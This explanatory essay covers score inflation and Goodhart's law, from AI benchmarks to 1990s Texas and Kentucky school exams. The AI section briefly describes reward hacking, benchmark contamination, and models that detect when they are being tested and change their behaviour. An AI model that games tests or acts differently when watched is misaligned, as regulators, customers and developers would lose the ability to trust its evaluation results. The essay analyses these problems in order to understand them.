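# Optimising for specific AI evaluations rather than the properties they are meant to measure

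## How a test stops measuring what it was built to measure

Companies that build AI models test them before release. Customers use the results to choose between products, regulators ask for them as evidence, and the companies use them to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards. All of these uses rely on the assumption that a model with a good score has the quality the test was designed to measure.

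Suppose two models take the same honesty test. Each gets a programming job with a hidden fault, and the evaluator records whether the model tells the user about it. The first model reports the fault because it is honest, and it would do the same with a medical question or a set of accounts. The second reports it because its developer saw how the test worked and trained it on thousands of programming jobs with hidden faults, rewarding it each time it reported one. Both models get the same passing score, so nobody can tell from the score whether the second model would admit a mistake if it were put in charge of the accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a real case of this. Training a model on scenarios like those in the company's own blackmail test improved the model's result on that test but not on separate audits. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues warned in *Teaching Claude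 Why* (2026) that this makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

The property is what people want a test to measure, such as a child's reading ability or a model's coding skill, honesty or ability to help someone make a weapon. An evaluation is any test of an AI model's capability or safety. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed and usually public sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare their models. A threshold is a line on a test or capability scale that triggers a decision when a model crosses it, such as release, a ban or stricter safeguards. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties such thresholds to the safeguards the company says it will have in place.

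Education researchers distinguish a target test, which carries consequences and which people therefore work towards, from an audit test, a second test of the same property that nobody was working towards. If the score on the target test rises by more than the property does, the excess is score inflation. The education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), reviewing a book by the Harvard testing specialist Daniel Koretz, reported that Koretz calls score inflation the "dirty secret of high-stakes testing".

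Score inflation is possible because a test samples only a small part of what it is meant to measure. Koretz's example is vocabulary. No exam can ask about every word a student might know, so examiners ask about a few and use the results to estimate the student's whole vocabulary. This works as long as the chosen words are typical of the others. If a teacher finds out which words are on the exam and drills them, the score goes up and the estimate is no longer reliable.

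### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate government programmes, described what is now called Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" act on the indicator, and the more it tends to distort the process it should be monitoring. The indicator becomes worse evidence, and the activity it measures gets worse as well.

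Campbell illustrated both with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. In some places, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the better the deal. Some burglars probably confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. These deals raised the clearance rate but made sentencing less just.

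Campbell said the same of schools. Achievement tests may well be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", he wrote, but when scores become the goal of teaching, the tests "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching too. His evidence was an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors brought teaching machines into schools for a fee that depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that they had delivered what was agreed, a higher score on that test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell added that people still debated whether tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests was acceptable. AI developers now face much the same debate.

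Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, studied how much money people and firms want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and found the relationship fairly stable. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, but remained stable for a narrower measure. Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the same thing happened in most developed countries, and that the relationship almost always failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

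The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell reached the idea before Goodhart and that each did so independently. Campbell's famous sentence appeared a year after Goodhart's footnote, but he had been proposing versions of it since 1969.

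Both laws are loose statements, and several different things can make them come true. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms. Campbell's law falls mostly under the one they call adversarial, in which somebody with different goals from the regulator's works on the measure. Their most basic mechanism, though, needs no such person. Write *G* for the property and *M* for the score, with

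*M* = *G* + noise,

and suppose a regulator who cannot see *G* approves everything for which *M* is at least some threshold *c*. The approved models will tend to have a high *G*, and they will also tend to have had good luck, so on average their true quality is below their scores. To put numbers on it: if noise accounts for half the variation in scores between models, and both parts follow a bell curve, then a model scoring 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average in the property. At 20 points above average the expected shortfall is 10. Nobody has cheated here, and no choice of measure avoids the effect unless the measure is exact.

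### Ways to a better result without a better model

A developer can train the model on the test's own questions and answers, or on the test distribution, meaning new tasks of the same kind. It can run many versions of a model and submit only the results it likes, thereby benefiting from the noise in the formula above. If a high score would bring restrictions, it can test with little effort and record a low one. The model itself may also earn the score without doing the task, by a route the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

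Reward hacking is the only item on that list that the model does rather than the developer. A rule against training on test questions therefore binds the company but doesn't stop a model from finding a shortcut itself.

Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident, because developers gather training text in bulk from the internet, where public benchmarks are also posted. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently entered the training set, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) recounts. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likens benchmarks to institutional examinations and argues that a high score can mix real generalisation with the exploitation of leaked material. The score alone does not show how much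 is due to each.

Teams can also game a test on purpose, with little to stop them. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), AI tests generally lack the proctors, identity checks and appeals used in high-stakes exams for people, so teams may train on test sets, submit as often as they like or report selectively, "often within current norms".

Training on the test distribution is harder to judge because practising a kind of task is also how anyone learns to do it, which is why people disagreed over Texarkana. If a model practises on thousands of new programming problems and becomes a better programmer, the developer has improved the property the benchmark is meant to measure, and the higher score is accurate. But the score doesn't measure how far the learning carries over to tasks unlike the test, which is what matters.

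Under-testing means putting too little effort into elicitation, the evaluators' term for bringing out a model's best performance. A model that could help with a dangerous task may fail at it if the evaluator writes a poor prompt, withholds useful tools or stops after two attempts. The developer then gets a low score without altering any results. Developers benefit from this only where low scores are welcome, which is rare for benchmarks but normal for tests of dangerous abilities.

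AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line, have the best opportunities for reward hacking. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines five cases with a confirmed shortcut and compares the score agents got using it with the score the intended skill would support. The shortcut inflated the score in all five, by between 0.447 and 1.00, where 1 is full marks. The smallest gap came from a science benchmark on which agents could find the research paper behind the question, and the score fell by 0.447 when they had no access to the answer. Because the paper selected cases with a known shortcut, its figures show how much a shortcut can raise a score but are little evidence of how many benchmarks have one.

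A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to the announcement *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, published by AAP, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance during it. A developer could do the same to a model on purpose, but a model can also come to treat tests differently without anyone directing it to, leaving no responsible engineer to question.

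### What a pass mark adds

Many of the decisions that rest on these tests are yes-or-no, so they need a threshold. Gasser and colleagues note that regulators want definitive thresholds and the public wants clear judgments, which is understandable. But a threshold changes a developer's incentives. The developer gets the whole reward for reaching it and nothing for extra points below or above it. Where crossing the threshold has drawbacks, as in a test for dangerous abilities, a developer does best by scoring just below it.

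A made-up example shows what follows. A property consists of 20 skills, and a model stands at 60 out of 100 on all of them. The test covers 4 of the skills, the developer knows which 4, and the pass mark is 80. One unit of effort adds one point to one skill. The cheapest way to pass is to put 20 units into each of the 4 tested skills, for 80 units in all. The test then reads 80, while the true average over all 20 skills is

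(4 × 80 + 16 × 60) / 20 = 64.

Raising every skill to 80 would take 20 × 20 = 400 units, five times as much. Moving effort from the whole property to the part the test covers is called narrowing.

| How the developer spends its effort | Units | Test reads | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the 4 tested skills | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| The same effort over all 20 skills | 80 | 64 | 64 |
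| Every skill raised to 80 | 400 | 80 | 80 |

The two middle rows have the same true average. Spreading 80 units evenly adds 4 points to each skill and brings the model's average to 64, the same as when the developer drills 4 skills. On these assumptions, narrowing leaves the model no worse than honest training would. The harm is that anyone who relies on the test believes the model has gained 20 points when it has gained 4, and the other 16 are score inflation.

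That result depends on every unit of effort adding the same number of points, which is seldom true because early points in a skill usually come more easily than later ones. Suppose the first ten points in any skill take one unit of effort each and the next ten take two each. Passing then takes 4 × (10 + 20) = 120 units, and the true average is again 64. Spreading those 120 units over all 20 skills would have raised each skill by 6 points and brought the average to 66. The developer ends up with a misleading score and a worse model than it could have had with the same effort, which are Campbell's two kinds of damage.

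A developer rewarded for every point on the test would still concentrate on the same 4 skills, so the pass mark doesn't cause the narrowing. It does make the reward all-or-nothing. After 60 units of effort, the model scores 75 and the developer has earned nothing. The last 20 units matter more to the developer than the first 60 did, so a leaked question or a lucky rerun is most tempting at that stage. Once the model passes, the developer has no further incentive from the test to improve it.

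The example also depends on the developer knowing which skills the test covers. Without that knowledge, only the full 400 units would make a pass certain, which is the reason for keeping tests secret. Koretz made the same point about schools in Education Week (2008), writing that teachers can prepare students in a way that inflates scores only if they can predict something about the coming test, whether its content, format, style or scoring, and that they usually can. He also warned that a well-designed test is not safe from inflation, and said some of the worst cases in the research literature came from a Kentucky testing programme built around the state's own standards. In the example, all 4 tested skills are real parts of the property, and scores are inflated because the developer neglects the other 16.

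### Checking one test against another

Outside the example, researchers can't look up the true average, so they estimate it with an audit test, which is a test of the same property that nobody was preparing for. They compare the gains on the target test and the audit test over the same period. If both scores rise by about the same amount, the improvement is probably real. If the target score rises and the audit score hardly moves, much of the gain is probably inflation.

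An audit test of 4 skills drawn at random from the 20 would show an average gain of 4 points, compared with 20 on the target test. The 16-point difference is the inflation. A single small audit can differ noticeably from that average, though. About 38% of such draws would contain none of the drilled skills and show no gain, and about 46% would contain one and show a gain of 5 points.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues were among the first to try this in schools, in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991). They studied a large, poor urban district, which they kept anonymous. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986, then switched to another on which schools felt pressure to do well. Third-grade maths scores fell by about half a school year with the new test, then recovered over the next few years as everyone got used to it. In 1990 the researchers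 gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school's maths result was about four academic months lower than in 1986. On up-to-date norms, it was about six months below the district's median on its current test that year.

Children may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, so the researchers gave other pupils a version of the current test with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the official one. This version didn't count either, and the scores were within about one academic month of the official ones. The researchers acknowledged that practice may have hidden some loss of effort, but it is unlikely that the two effects cancelled out so closely.

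The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had again fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on it as on the current test. The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the current test but included open-ended questions, and used two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on the current one in maths, and three months lower in reading.

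The answer therefore depends partly on the audit test. One that resembles the target test too closely will miss some of the inflation. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills can raise scores on both tests, which makes the gap between them smaller than it should be. Similarly, a common way to look for contamination in an AI benchmark is to reword its questions and see whether the model's score drops. *CleanScore* (2026) cautions that this catches only the part of the effect that differs between the original and the rewrite, so finding no drop is much weaker evidence about contamination as a whole. An audit test that is too different from the target can overstate the inflation, because pupils may have really learned something that it doesn't cover. The comparison can be made for a whole state in Texas, where scores on the state exam rose fast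 in the 1990s.

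## Texas school tests in the 1990s: large gains on the state exam, smaller gains elsewhere

Texas introduced a state exam, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in 1990 and was running it in full across the state by 1994. Pupils sat it in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade, roughly ages 8 to 14, and again in tenth grade. Some grades also had writing, science or social studies papers. Most questions were multiple-choice. Pupils had to pass to graduate from high school, and their scores affected the performance reviews, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. During the 1990s scores rose so much, for minority pupils as well as white ones, that people began to speak of a "Texas miracle".

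TAAS was also easy to prepare for. The state wrote new questions every year but published them after the exam, and each year's exam closely resembled the last in topics, wording, diagrams and question types. A teacher with a few old exams could predict much of the next one, and Koretz says this predictability makes score inflation possible.

### The national test as an audit test

Researchers used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government has run since 1969, as an audit test. A national panel of experts decides what it covers, so it doesn't follow any one state's curriculum. Trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give it in a sample of schools in each participating state. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more of a subject than one pupil could get through in the time allowed.

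In the 1990s NAEP gave results for the country and for states, but not for individual pupils, schools or districts, so a school had nothing to gain by drilling pupils for it. Its results do matter to state officials, because the government publishes them and people compare states. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes".

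Children may not try very hard on such a test, which would lower their scores. But as long as they try about equally hard each time, the change in scores from one year to another is still a fair measure of improvement.

### What the RAND researchers found

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the two tests for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). The tests use different scales, so the researchers converted each gain into an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. If it is 40 points and the average rises by 10, the effect size is 10/40 = 0.25. Small classes had an effect of about that size on third-grade reading in a Tennessee study. The gap between white and Black pupils on large American tests has ranged from 0.8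 to 1.2 standard deviations.

Fourth-grade reading gives the clearest comparison, because NAEP and TAAS both cover 1994 to 1998. On NAEP, white pupils in Texas gained 0.13 standard deviations and pupils of colour gained 0.15. On TAAS, white pupils gained 0.31 and pupils of colour gained as much as 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average fourth-grader of 1998 would have ranked at about the 55th or 56th percentile in 1994 on NAEP, and between the 62nd and 69th on TAAS. More than half of the TAAS gain therefore did not appear on NAEP (0.18 of 0.31 for white pupils, and as much as 0.34 of 0.49 for pupils of colour).

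NAEP reading scores rose across the country in those years. In Texas, only white pupils gained more than the national trend, by 0.08.

In fourth-grade maths, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national rise, so they had probably learned a good deal more maths. Their TAAS gains were much larger. In eighth-grade maths, Texas was only slightly ahead of the country on NAEP, and its TAAS gains were again far larger.

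| Grade and subject | NAEP gain in Texas | Compared with the country | TAAS gain, 1994–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading | 0.13 to 0.15 (1994–98) | About the same | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Fourth-grade maths | 0.25 to 0.43 (1992–96) | Well above | Much larger than on NAEP |
| Eighth-grade maths | Small (1992–96) | Slightly above | Much larger than on NAEP |
| Eighth-grade reading | No comparison possible | No comparison possible | 0.28 to 0.45 |

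In the maths comparison, the two periods overlap by only two years, because NAEP tested maths in 1992 and 1996 while the TAAS figures run from 1994 to 1998. If Texas pupils improved faster after 1996 than they had before 1994, part of the difference between the TAAS and NAEP gains comes from the dates. The reading comparison doesn't have this problem, and it also shows a larger gain on TAAS.

Klein and colleagues also used NAEP to follow one age group, comparing fourth-graders in 1992 with eighth-graders in 1996. The samples contained different children from the same generation. In maths, white pupils gained 56 points in Texas and 54 nationally, black pupils gained 50 in both, and Hispanic pupils gained 47 in Texas and 49 nationally. In reading, every group in Texas gained one point less than its national counterpart. So Texas children learned at about the same speed as others between fourth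 and eighth grade. However, this method can't detect anything schools achieved before fourth grade, and fourth-grade maths was where Texas did best.

The two tests differ most in their racial gaps. In 1998 the average white fourth-grader in Texas scored a full standard deviation above the average Black fourth-grader in NAEP reading, a slightly wider gap than four years earlier. On TAAS the gap was smaller to begin with and shrank to about half the size of the NAEP gap by 1998. The gap between white and Hispanic pupils also widened slightly on NAEP and shrank on TAAS. At the time, the state's education commissioner was publicly taking credit for closing these gaps.

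Some of the narrowing may have happened because TAAS was too easy. White pupils were more likely to be near the top score already, which left them less room to raise their scores. But the same ceiling would have held down the overall TAAS gains, so with a harder exam the difference between the gains on the two tests would have been even larger.

### The 20 schools

The RAND team first became interested in Texas because of an odd result from another project. In spring 1997 about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 schools took TAAS, and a few weeks later they took three other tests. These were a multiple-choice science test and a maths test with written answers, both from the commercial Stanford 9 series, and a test in which pupils carried out science experiments and wrote about them.

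Schools that do well on one test usually do well on others. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between schools' average scores on the three added tests ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, but the correlations between TAAS and those tests ranged from –0.07 to 0.21. The correlation between TAAS maths and the other maths test was 0.02, so a school's average on one was practically no help in predicting its average on the other.

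For individual pupils, the correlations between TAAS and the other tests were more ordinary, at 0.42 to 0.53. Stronger pupils still tended to get higher TAAS scores, but schools' TAAS averages did not show which schools were stronger. This could happen if some schools prepared for TAAS much harder than others. TAAS maths scores also correlated far more closely with TAAS reading scores (0.81) than with scores on the other maths test (0.46), as one would expect if pupils had picked up a general skill at taking TAAS.

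Poorer schools had lower averages on the added tests, as they usually do, but not on TAAS. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from this, because the schools came from one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample. Their caution was justified, because TAAS scores across all Texas schools do show the expected strong link with poverty, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed out. The correlation of 0.02 is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 schools. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.46, which is still well below the 0.78 between the two Stanford tests. The results from the 20 schools are a reason for suspicion, but the NAEP comparison is much better evidence.

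### What schools did to raise scores

Klein and colleagues weren't certain why results on the two tests diverged, but they thought a plausible explanation was that many schools spent a great deal of class time on narrow preparation for TAAS. Not all exam preparation inflates scores, however.

A school can take time from subjects the exam leaves out and give it to reading and maths. Children may then become better readers but learn less science or history. Although this harms their education, it can't explain the Texas results, because extra reading lessons would have raised NAEP reading scores as well.

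A teacher can also narrow a subject by moving time from some topics to others, as in the 20-skill example. If a maths exam asks for the area of a rectangle every year and never the area of a triangle, the teacher has a good reason to stop teaching the area of a triangle.

Coaching on format means teaching pupils to handle the form of the questions, for example how to rule out the two unlikely answers in a multiple-choice item. A little coaching makes scores more accurate, since a child who has never seen an answer sheet may lose marks for that reason alone. Further coaching raises marks without adding knowledge. Ho and Polikoff list coaching among the common side effects of judging schools by test scores, along with the shifting of time, which they call reallocation, cheating, and concentrating on pupils near the cut-off.

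Klein and colleagues cited research in which Texas teachers said they spent especially large amounts of class time on test preparation. Teachers in low-performing schools reported more of it than others. Those schools typically have many poor and minority pupils, so the extra preparation could explain why the racial gap in scores narrowed on the state exam (TAAS) but not on the national one (NAEP). Some schools also hired outside contractors to work with teachers and pupils on TAAS.

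Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, measured how predictable state exams can be. They matched each question on maths and English exams from three states to the part of the state's curriculum it tested. The exams were set after the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 had pushed every state into regular testing. They tested some parts of the curriculum year after year and consistently left others out, and a small number of topics typically accounted for a large share of the marks. Pupils did better on the topics that came up often, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them. This evidence is indirect, because examiners may keep returning to a topic that is central to the subject, and teachers would have taught it thoroughly anyway.

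Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, used Texas pupils' results on individual TAAS and NAEP questions from the 1990s to investigate why TAAS scores rose faster. Differences in the skills tested and the format of the questions explained the gap for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders. Several obvious differences between the tests did not explain it, including NAEP's use of questions with written answers and its rule that pupils could use calculators, rulers or protractors on many of the others.

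The fourth-grade result fits narrowing and coaching well. If pupils improved most on the kinds of question on TAAS, and NAEP had fewer of them, the NAEP average would rise less. The eighth-grade result is more puzzling, because something other than the mix of skills and formats raised the older pupils' TAAS scores. Teachers may have drilled pupils on details too fine for Jacob's categories to capture. Pupils may also have started trying harder on an exam that counted, or some may have had improper help.

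The gains may also reflect a change in which pupils took the exam, since a school can raise its average by leaving out its weakest pupils. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that elementary schools in a large Texas district excluded children through special-education and language exemptions, and that other children's scores were missing. The district's gains on the state exam did not appear on the Stanford 9, a low-stakes test. In its high schools, tenth-grade scores and school ratings rose as the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school rose sharply. Pupils who never reached tenth grade were not counted in the tenth-grade average. Similar changes may have inflated the state's NAEP results too. Klein and colleagues cited evidence that Texas was excluding more disabled pupils from testing over this period, while the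 country as a whole was excluding fewer.

### Kentucky and other states

Kentucky is a useful second case because its exam, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, was meant to measure much the same things as NAEP. Koretz and his colleague Sheila Barron examined it in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Koretz later described the reading results to an audience in Washington, as reported in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008). Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state exam but slipped slightly on NAEP, and Koretz called the state gains "bogus".

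Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers attributed the first rise in scores at their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the exam than to better knowledge or skills.

Reading in Kentucky did improve later. The state's average in fourth-grade NAEP reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. There was some doubt about the gain at first, because schools had excluded 8.9% of pupils in 1998, up from 3.9% in 1994. Lauress Wise used the state's own exam results to estimate how the excluded pupils would have affected the average, and found that the gain was as large as first reported, according to Hoff (1999), *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. So the state exam had recorded a big improvement when NAEP recorded none, and real progress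 came afterwards. Nobody has shown that the exam caused this progress, but the early score inflation evidently didn't prevent it.

Two years of NAEP results for a single state are weak evidence, though. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, and *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimated that about half the variation in its two-year state trends is error. The Texas reading gap is too big to be explained by that error. It was between three and six times the standard error in Wise's figures for Kentucky's four-year change, which was 2.1 points, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations.

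Reardon and colleagues also pooled 628 state trends from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022. Pooling evens out much of the noise. On average, state test scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Jacob's figures for four states in the 1990s work out at 0.08, and another study found the same for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. The Texas reading figures come to between 0.09 and 0.17 per two years, so the gap there grew faster than average, but Texas was not unique. At the recent rate, ten years would produce a gap of 0.25, about the size of the small-class effect in Tennessee. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since state tests and NAEP don't cover exactly the same material.

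### Did Texas do well on NAEP after all?

A few months before Klein's paper, a different RAND team published results that were very favourable to Texas. In *Improving Student Achievement*, Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues (2000) concluded that maths scores were rising in most states, that extra resources couldn't explain the gains, and that school reforms were the likely cause. They used seven NAEP tests that pupils in 44 states took between 1990 and 1996. Texas was in a group of states whose scores rose at twice the national rate, and it ranked first after the researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *State Near the Bottom in National School Analysis*. In an earlier study for the National Education Goals Panel, Grissmer found that Texas and North Carolina made the largest average NAEP gains of any states between 1990 and 1997.

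Both RAND studies came out during the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas governor George W. Bush was a candidate. Education Next said that neither held up to much scrutiny and that the publicity around them had hindered serious discussion. It also noted that Klein and colleagues, unlike Grissmer's team, had not adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, and that the two teams had used different sets of NAEP tests.

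The two teams disagreed about whether Texas was exceptional on NAEP. But Grissmer's team was comparing Texas with other states, whereas score inflation is about whether Texas pupils improved as much on NAEP as on TAAS. Both teams could be largely right, since Texas schools may well have improved faster than most and TAAS may still have exaggerated the improvement. Even in fourth-grade maths, where Klein's figures look best for Texas, the TAAS gains were much larger than the NAEP gains.

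Some of the favourable findings were also about how high Texas scored at one time, not how much it improved. The Christian Science Monitor's *School reform pays off* reported that pupils in Texas scored 11 points higher on NAEP than those in California, although the two states had a similar mix of poor, Black and Hispanic children. Texas schools may deserve credit for this gap, but it does not show whether a rise in TAAS scores in the 1990s was genuine.

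### Different content

Education Next also argued that pupils should be expected to improve more on an exam that matches their state's curriculum than on a general national test. Texas teachers were supposed to teach the Texas curriculum, so if TAAS tested it and NAEP tested something else, a larger gain on TAAS could mean that teachers were doing their job.

Klein and colleagues had no direct answer because they didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. Instead, they asked how different reading and maths could be in Texas from the rest of the country. Jacob's fourth-grade result gives the objection some support, since differences between the tests did explain the gap there. The skills that TAAS emphasised were real, and pupils got better at them.

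The objection holds only if the exam covered the state's curriculum evenly. If it repeatedly tested some parts and left others out, as Jennings and Bearak found in later state exams, a higher score doesn't show that pupils know the whole curriculum. The objection is also weak for Kentucky's exam, which the state had designed to resemble NAEP. It doesn't apply to the eighth-graders Jacob studied, whose extra TAAS gains had some other cause.

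Texas said that its pupils' achievement had risen and that the gap between white and minority children was closing. The NAEP reading results support only a small part of the first claim and none of the second. Texas could reasonably have made the narrower claim that its pupils had become much better at what TAAS tested.

### Cheating and lax security

Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, accepts that scores can be misleading but blames cheating and poor test security rather than high stakes. He draws on the work of John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who found in the 1980s that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial elementary-school tests. Districts bought and ran these tests themselves, so they could look at the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time and use the same version year after year. Only one of the tests Cannell studied, an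 earlier Texas exam, carried serious official consequences. Phelps concludes that administrators' desire for good publicity was enough to inflate scores.

He is right that inflation can happen without formal stakes, but his evidence that stakes don't matter is much weaker. He estimated inflation by taking each state's lead over the national average on the commercial tests and subtracting its lead on NAEP. Estimated inflation was 11.4 percentage points in states that had a high-stakes test and 8.2 in states that didn't. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction we would expect if stakes mattered. States with lax security averaged 10.6 points and those with tight security 8.9, a smaller difference. Both comparisons use only about two dozen states. Most of the states with tight security also had high-stakes tests, so the effects of security and stakes are hard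 to separate. The figures also come mainly from low-stakes commercial tests, so they are weak evidence of how far scores rise on the high-stakes exam itself.

Phelps adds that coaching hardly works, citing a review of studies in which coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal part and 0.16 in maths. But 0.16 is about as much as Texas fourth-graders gained in NAEP reading over four years, and the SAT courses were short. Pupils can practise for the state exam every week at school, and they take it every year.

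Phelps argues more convincingly that high stakes can improve learning. He cites the economist John Bishop, who found that pupils in places with a demanding graduation exam learned more, as measured by no-stakes tests taken years before that exam. If so, high stakes can increase both learning and score inflation, which would fit the fourth-grade maths results in Texas.

Koretz and colleagues' study of an anonymous district also counts against cheating as the main cause. If teachers there had leaked answers or corrected answer sheets, scores on a new version of the current test should have been far below the official ones, and they weren't. Scores dropped only on tests of a different design, which suggests that pupils had learned how to do the current kind of test.

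No one ran the same check in Texas. Teachers gave TAAS to their own classes, and there were documented cases of cheating, so cheating may account for some of the gain. Even a little cheating could have mattered to a particular school, because schools and state officials usually reported TAAS results as the percentage of pupils who passed, and a few extra passes could change that figure noticeably. This gave teachers a reason to think about which pupils were close to passing.

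## Pupils near the pass mark: how a cut-off directs effort

When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, its teachers have a reason to give the most help to pupils who are close to passing. This is true even if the exam covers the whole subject evenly and nobody can guess the questions. So even with a good test, a pass mark can lead a school that teaches every topic properly to neglect some of its pupils.

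In January 2002 President Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which extended a system much like the Texas one to the whole country. Every state had to test pupils in reading and maths each year from third to eighth grade, and at least once in high school. Each state set its own standard for "proficient". Schools had to make "adequate yearly progress" towards getting every pupil to that standard by 2014, both overall and within groups such as Black pupils or children from poor families. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe penalties, such as having to offer transfers to other schools or replace staff.

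Suppose the pass mark is 70, as it was on the TAAS scale. A child who improves from 69 to 70 adds one pass. A child who improves from 30 to 60 has learned far more but adds no passes, and a child who improves from 75 to 95 adds none either. If 48 of a school's 100 pupils are passing and it needs 50, the quickest way to get there is to find two children scoring in the high 60s and raise them to 70.

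The 2014 goal should have given schools a reason to start early with the child at 30, who would have to pass eventually. But a teacher usually has a class for one year, and a school at risk of a penalty this year can't wait several years for that child to pass.

### Which pupils gained

In *Below the Bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) studied how one urban elementary school responded to the Texas rating system. A newer state exam had replaced TAAS by then, but pass rates still mattered. Teachers sorted children by their chances of passing and moved resources to the "bubble kids", those they thought were on the threshold of passing. Booher-Jennings called this "educational triage", after the way hospitals sort patients in an emergency. She concluded that the teachers were trying to create the appearance of improving scores. Because she studied only one school, her findings don't establish how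 common triage is.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for the same effect in the test scores of Chicago's public schools. In 1996 the city began holding schools to account for their results, and No Child Left Behind followed in 2002. They compared children who took an exam just after it began to carry consequences with children who had similar previous scores and had taken the same exam before it did. After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the ability range made noteworthy gains in reading and maths, but the weakest pupils did not. The working-paper version (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) reported only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest pupils.

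The proficiency standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and the pattern of gains changed with it. That change is hard to explain if the weakest children gained nothing simply because they were too far behind for a year's extra help to show. It is also hard to explain if teachers were only working harder or only drilling the tested topics. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

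In *Teaching to the rating*, Reback (2008) used records of individual Texas pupils from the 1990s to calculate how much each child's improvement would help the school's rating. Children did better than expected when their own scores were especially important to the rating. Weak pupils also did better in maths when many of their classmates' scores were important, even if their own were not, but stronger pupils didn't. So some of the help went to particular children, and some reached other struggling pupils more broadly.

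Studies in other places disagree about how many children lose out. Dee and Jacob (2010) describe two in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. In Krieg's study of Washington state, both the weakest and the strongest pupils did worse when their school was at risk of penalties. In Ballou and Springer's study of seven states, the law generally raised scores on a low-stakes test, particularly for weaker pupils. Schools therefore sometimes respond to a pass mark with triage, but not always.

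### Why pass rates mislead

A pass rate can also be a poor measure of progress even when no teacher has done anything wrong. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and every pupil improves by 20 points, the change in the pass rate depends on where the state has set the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Passing before | Passing after | Change in percentage points |
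|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.7% | 98.6% | +0.9 |
| 400 | 84.1% | 88.5% | +4.4 |
| 500 | 50.0% | 57.9% | +7.9 |
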